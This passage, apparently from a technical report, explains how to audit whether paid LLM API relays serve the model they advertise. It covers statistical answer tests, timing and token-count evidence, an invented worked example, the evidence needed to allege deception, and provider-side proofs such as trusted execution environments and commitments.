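5. **Test the reference against itself.** Use different days and, if possible, different hosts. The official Astra API's accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 99.2% between collections in the relay study, so a gap of two or three points means little.
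6. **Choose probes, and measure what they miss.** Wu and colleagues kept questions that the official model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. In simulations, their test still caught only 4% of cases in which a relay replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.
7. **Set the threshold beforehand.** Also fix the number of requests, the treatment of refusals and the correction for testing many endpoints. Wu and colleagues tried a second price comparison after the first gave p = 0.07, and got p = 0.02. They rightly say that the later result is not stronger evidence.
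8. **Run the test.** Alternate between the endpoint and the reference, save the raw responses, and don't count failed requests as wrong answers.
9. **Repeat it on another day**, with new answers from the reference.
10. **Look for corroboration** in token counts, returned model names, error messages and timing, and ask the provider for an explanation.

Researchers who use a relay for a long study need more than one audit. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few probes into their normal requests every day or every few thousand requests.

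### Timing and metadata as corroboration

Timing comes last because a normal result doesn't prove that an endpoint runs the claimed model, and an unusual one has many possible explanations. In the shadow API study, Zhang and colleagues compared how much response times varied at each endpoint and at the official API. Of the 11 endpoints whose answers matched another model, six had response times that varied more than twice as much as the official API's on at least one benchmark, as did six of the other 13. Variable timing therefore hardly distinguished the two groups.

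Under their proposed audit procedure, users should nevertheless avoid an endpoint if the standard deviation of its response times exceeds 15% of the mean. That seems too strict, because a busy but honest relay could easily fail. A large change in timing is better used as a reason to repeat the answer test.

Token counts can suggest a cause for a mismatch other than a substituted model. In the study by Wu and colleagues, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. One of them, whose Claude Opus 5 scored about 19 points below the official version, reported about 59,500 extra tokens and seemed to wrap requests in instructions for a coding tool, which could have lowered its accuracy. Three other relays reported 4,416 to 4,418 tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36, so they may share a supplier or a hidden prompt.

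Extra tokens can still harm the customer. The researchers could check the account balance at only one relay in this group, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a relay sells access to Model P, a proprietary model. The auditor prepares 200 private factual questions and stores the official API's answers. When the auditor asks the official API the same questions again, four answers disagree with the stored ones. Using the same method as KBF, the auditor calculates that the official API's true disagreement rate could be as high as 5.7%, and sets α at 0.01 before contacting the relay. The relay fails if 21 or more of its answers disagree with the stored ones.

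| Measurement | Official API | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.8 s | 0.9 s |
| Tokens per second | 52 | 50 |
| Reported input tokens for a long prompt | 1,204 | 1,204 |
| Disagreements, November 3 | 4 of 200 | 46 of 200 |
| Disagreements, November 10 | 3 of 200 | 43 of 200 |
| Closest of 60 known models, from one-word answers | Model P | Model Q |

The relay's timing and token counts look normal, but it fails the answer test on both days. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because an honest endpoint with a 5.7% disagreement rate would produce 46 or more disagreements in fewer than one in a billion audits. A hidden prompt or a changed setting is more plausible. To test these explanations, the auditor queries the official API with reasoning turned off and under three different system prompts, and never gets more than 12 disagreements.

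The normal timing is weak evidence in the relay's favour. Suppose 90% of honest relays would show normal timing, and so would 60% of relays that serve Model Q, because Q runs at a similar speed or the operator adds delays. Normal timing then multiplies the odds of substitution by 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, which is far too little to outweigh the evidence from the answers. The matching token counts add little because a relay can copy them.

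The auditor may publish this sentence:

> On November 3 and 10, 2026, the endpoint sold as Model P disagreed with the developer's API on 46 and 43 of 200 factual questions. When we retested the developer's API against itself, it disagreed on 4 and 3. The endpoint's one-word answers were closer to Model Q's than to those of 59 other models.

The published report should also include the settings, the tests with changed settings and the provider's reply. The auditor cannot yet claim that the relay serves Model Q, that it does so for every customer, or that it is cheating.

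### From a difference to deception

Each stronger statement needs additional evidence:

| Statement | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint differs from the reference | A failed test with a threshold set beforehand, and a reference that agrees with itself | Whether the model, a setting, a hidden prompt or the software caused it |
| Its answers are consistent with Model Q | Q is clearly the closest of a stated list on more than one day | Whether it is an unlisted relative of Q, or Model P with unusual settings |
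| It served Model Q | Independent evidence of a different type that also points to Q | Whether it did so by mistake, and for which customers |
| The operator deceived customers | Evidence of what the operator knew, such as internal messages, routing rules or an admission | Depends on the evidence |

Naming the model served in place of the advertised one requires a stable match. Parikh's test matched one endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash to Qwen 3.8 27B during the audit and to Grok 4.5 four days later. The advertised model was never the closest match, but there was no good reason to name either substitute because the match changed. Parikh left the case unresolved. The Llama 4 Maverick case was much stronger because three kinds of evidence all pointed to Gemma 4.

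Similar answers don't prove that one model derives from another. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model. Bruckner found that its distance from the open-weight Qwen3 235B was 0.141, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh later found that the two models were each other's closest match. These results make Qwen3 a plausible base model, but Writer has not named one, and neither Bruckner nor Parikh concludes that Palmyra derives from Qwen.

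Zhang and colleagues use "deceptive model claim" for any endpoint sold as one model whose fingerprint matches a different model. They explain that the term doesn't establish intent, but many readers will take "deceptive" as an accusation. "Mismatched model claim" would describe the evidence better.

An operator can serve the wrong model without knowing it, because of a configuration error or because its own supplier substituted the model. External testing could provide some evidence of intent if an endpoint repeatedly answered published probes as the advertised model would, but answered equivalent private questions as a cheaper model would. An ordinary configuration error would rarely cause this difference. The auditor would still have to rule out stored answers to the published probes as the cause.

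Researchers disagree about when to contact providers. Parikh contacted the provider before publishing the Maverick finding. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow API operators during the study because the services might have changed their behaviour or gone offline. Bruckner named companies without notifying them first, and released the raw data so that they could check or contest the results. For an auditor who plans to name a provider, it seems best to follow Parikh by saving the evidence and then asking for an explanation before publishing.

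### Proofs that need the provider's cooperation

A provider that wants to prove which model it runs can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a key that depends on the chip's manufacturer.
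3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
4. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, so the server's owner cannot replace the answer.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama-3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, so busy providers would lose little capacity on this setup.

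The customer has to know which hash to expect. Anyone can compute it for an open-weight model, but for a proprietary model the developer or a trusted inspector would have to publish it. The software must also be open to inspection, because the customer can't learn what secret software does from its hash.

Few customers can use this protection today. *Beyond Training* reports that, as of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference, and neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offered protected inference through its API. It describes the technology as ready at the infrastructure level and estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement within two to three years.

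*FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a TEE moves the customer's trust to the chip maker's keys and software, and that the method depends on particular graphics cards. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a way to trust less hardware, in which a small program in a TEE sends the heavy computation to an ordinary graphics card and checks the results before using them. The customer therefore doesn't have to trust the card, which may be faulty or controlled by a dishonest operator.

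Verifiable computation relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model's weights. The main problem is speed. The most efficient system cited in *FlashProve-Next* takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a server with eight H100 cards takes to process the prompt. If processing takes 0.2 seconds, the proof takes about 14 to 19 seconds.

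These systems also prove the output of an integer version of the model, while real servers usually use floating-point numbers. Because of rounding, the two versions can choose different tokens, so an honest provider could be unable to prove an answer it really generated.

Commitments take less computation. The provider publishes a tag that it cannot later match to altered data, and then shows that its computation fits the tag. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version adds 0.97% to the provider's running time for LLaMA2. Checking takes the customer 0.12% of that running time and doesn't require a powerful graphics card. The paper measures robustness against particular attacks, and the results may not hold for others.

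A customer can also recompute a sample of answers, but only if the model is open-weight, the provider shares the random seed, and the customer has the full input.

Signed receipts would help with relays in particular. If a customer trusts OpenAI and suspects a relay, OpenAI's signature on the model name, request and answer would let the customer detect a substitution or an altered reply. A receipt proves little when the signer is the company under suspicion, as *FlashProve-Next* notes. Wu and colleagues point out that a signature protects only the fields it covers. Signing the answer doesn't verify the bill, and even a signed token count doesn't by itself show that the provider counted correctly.
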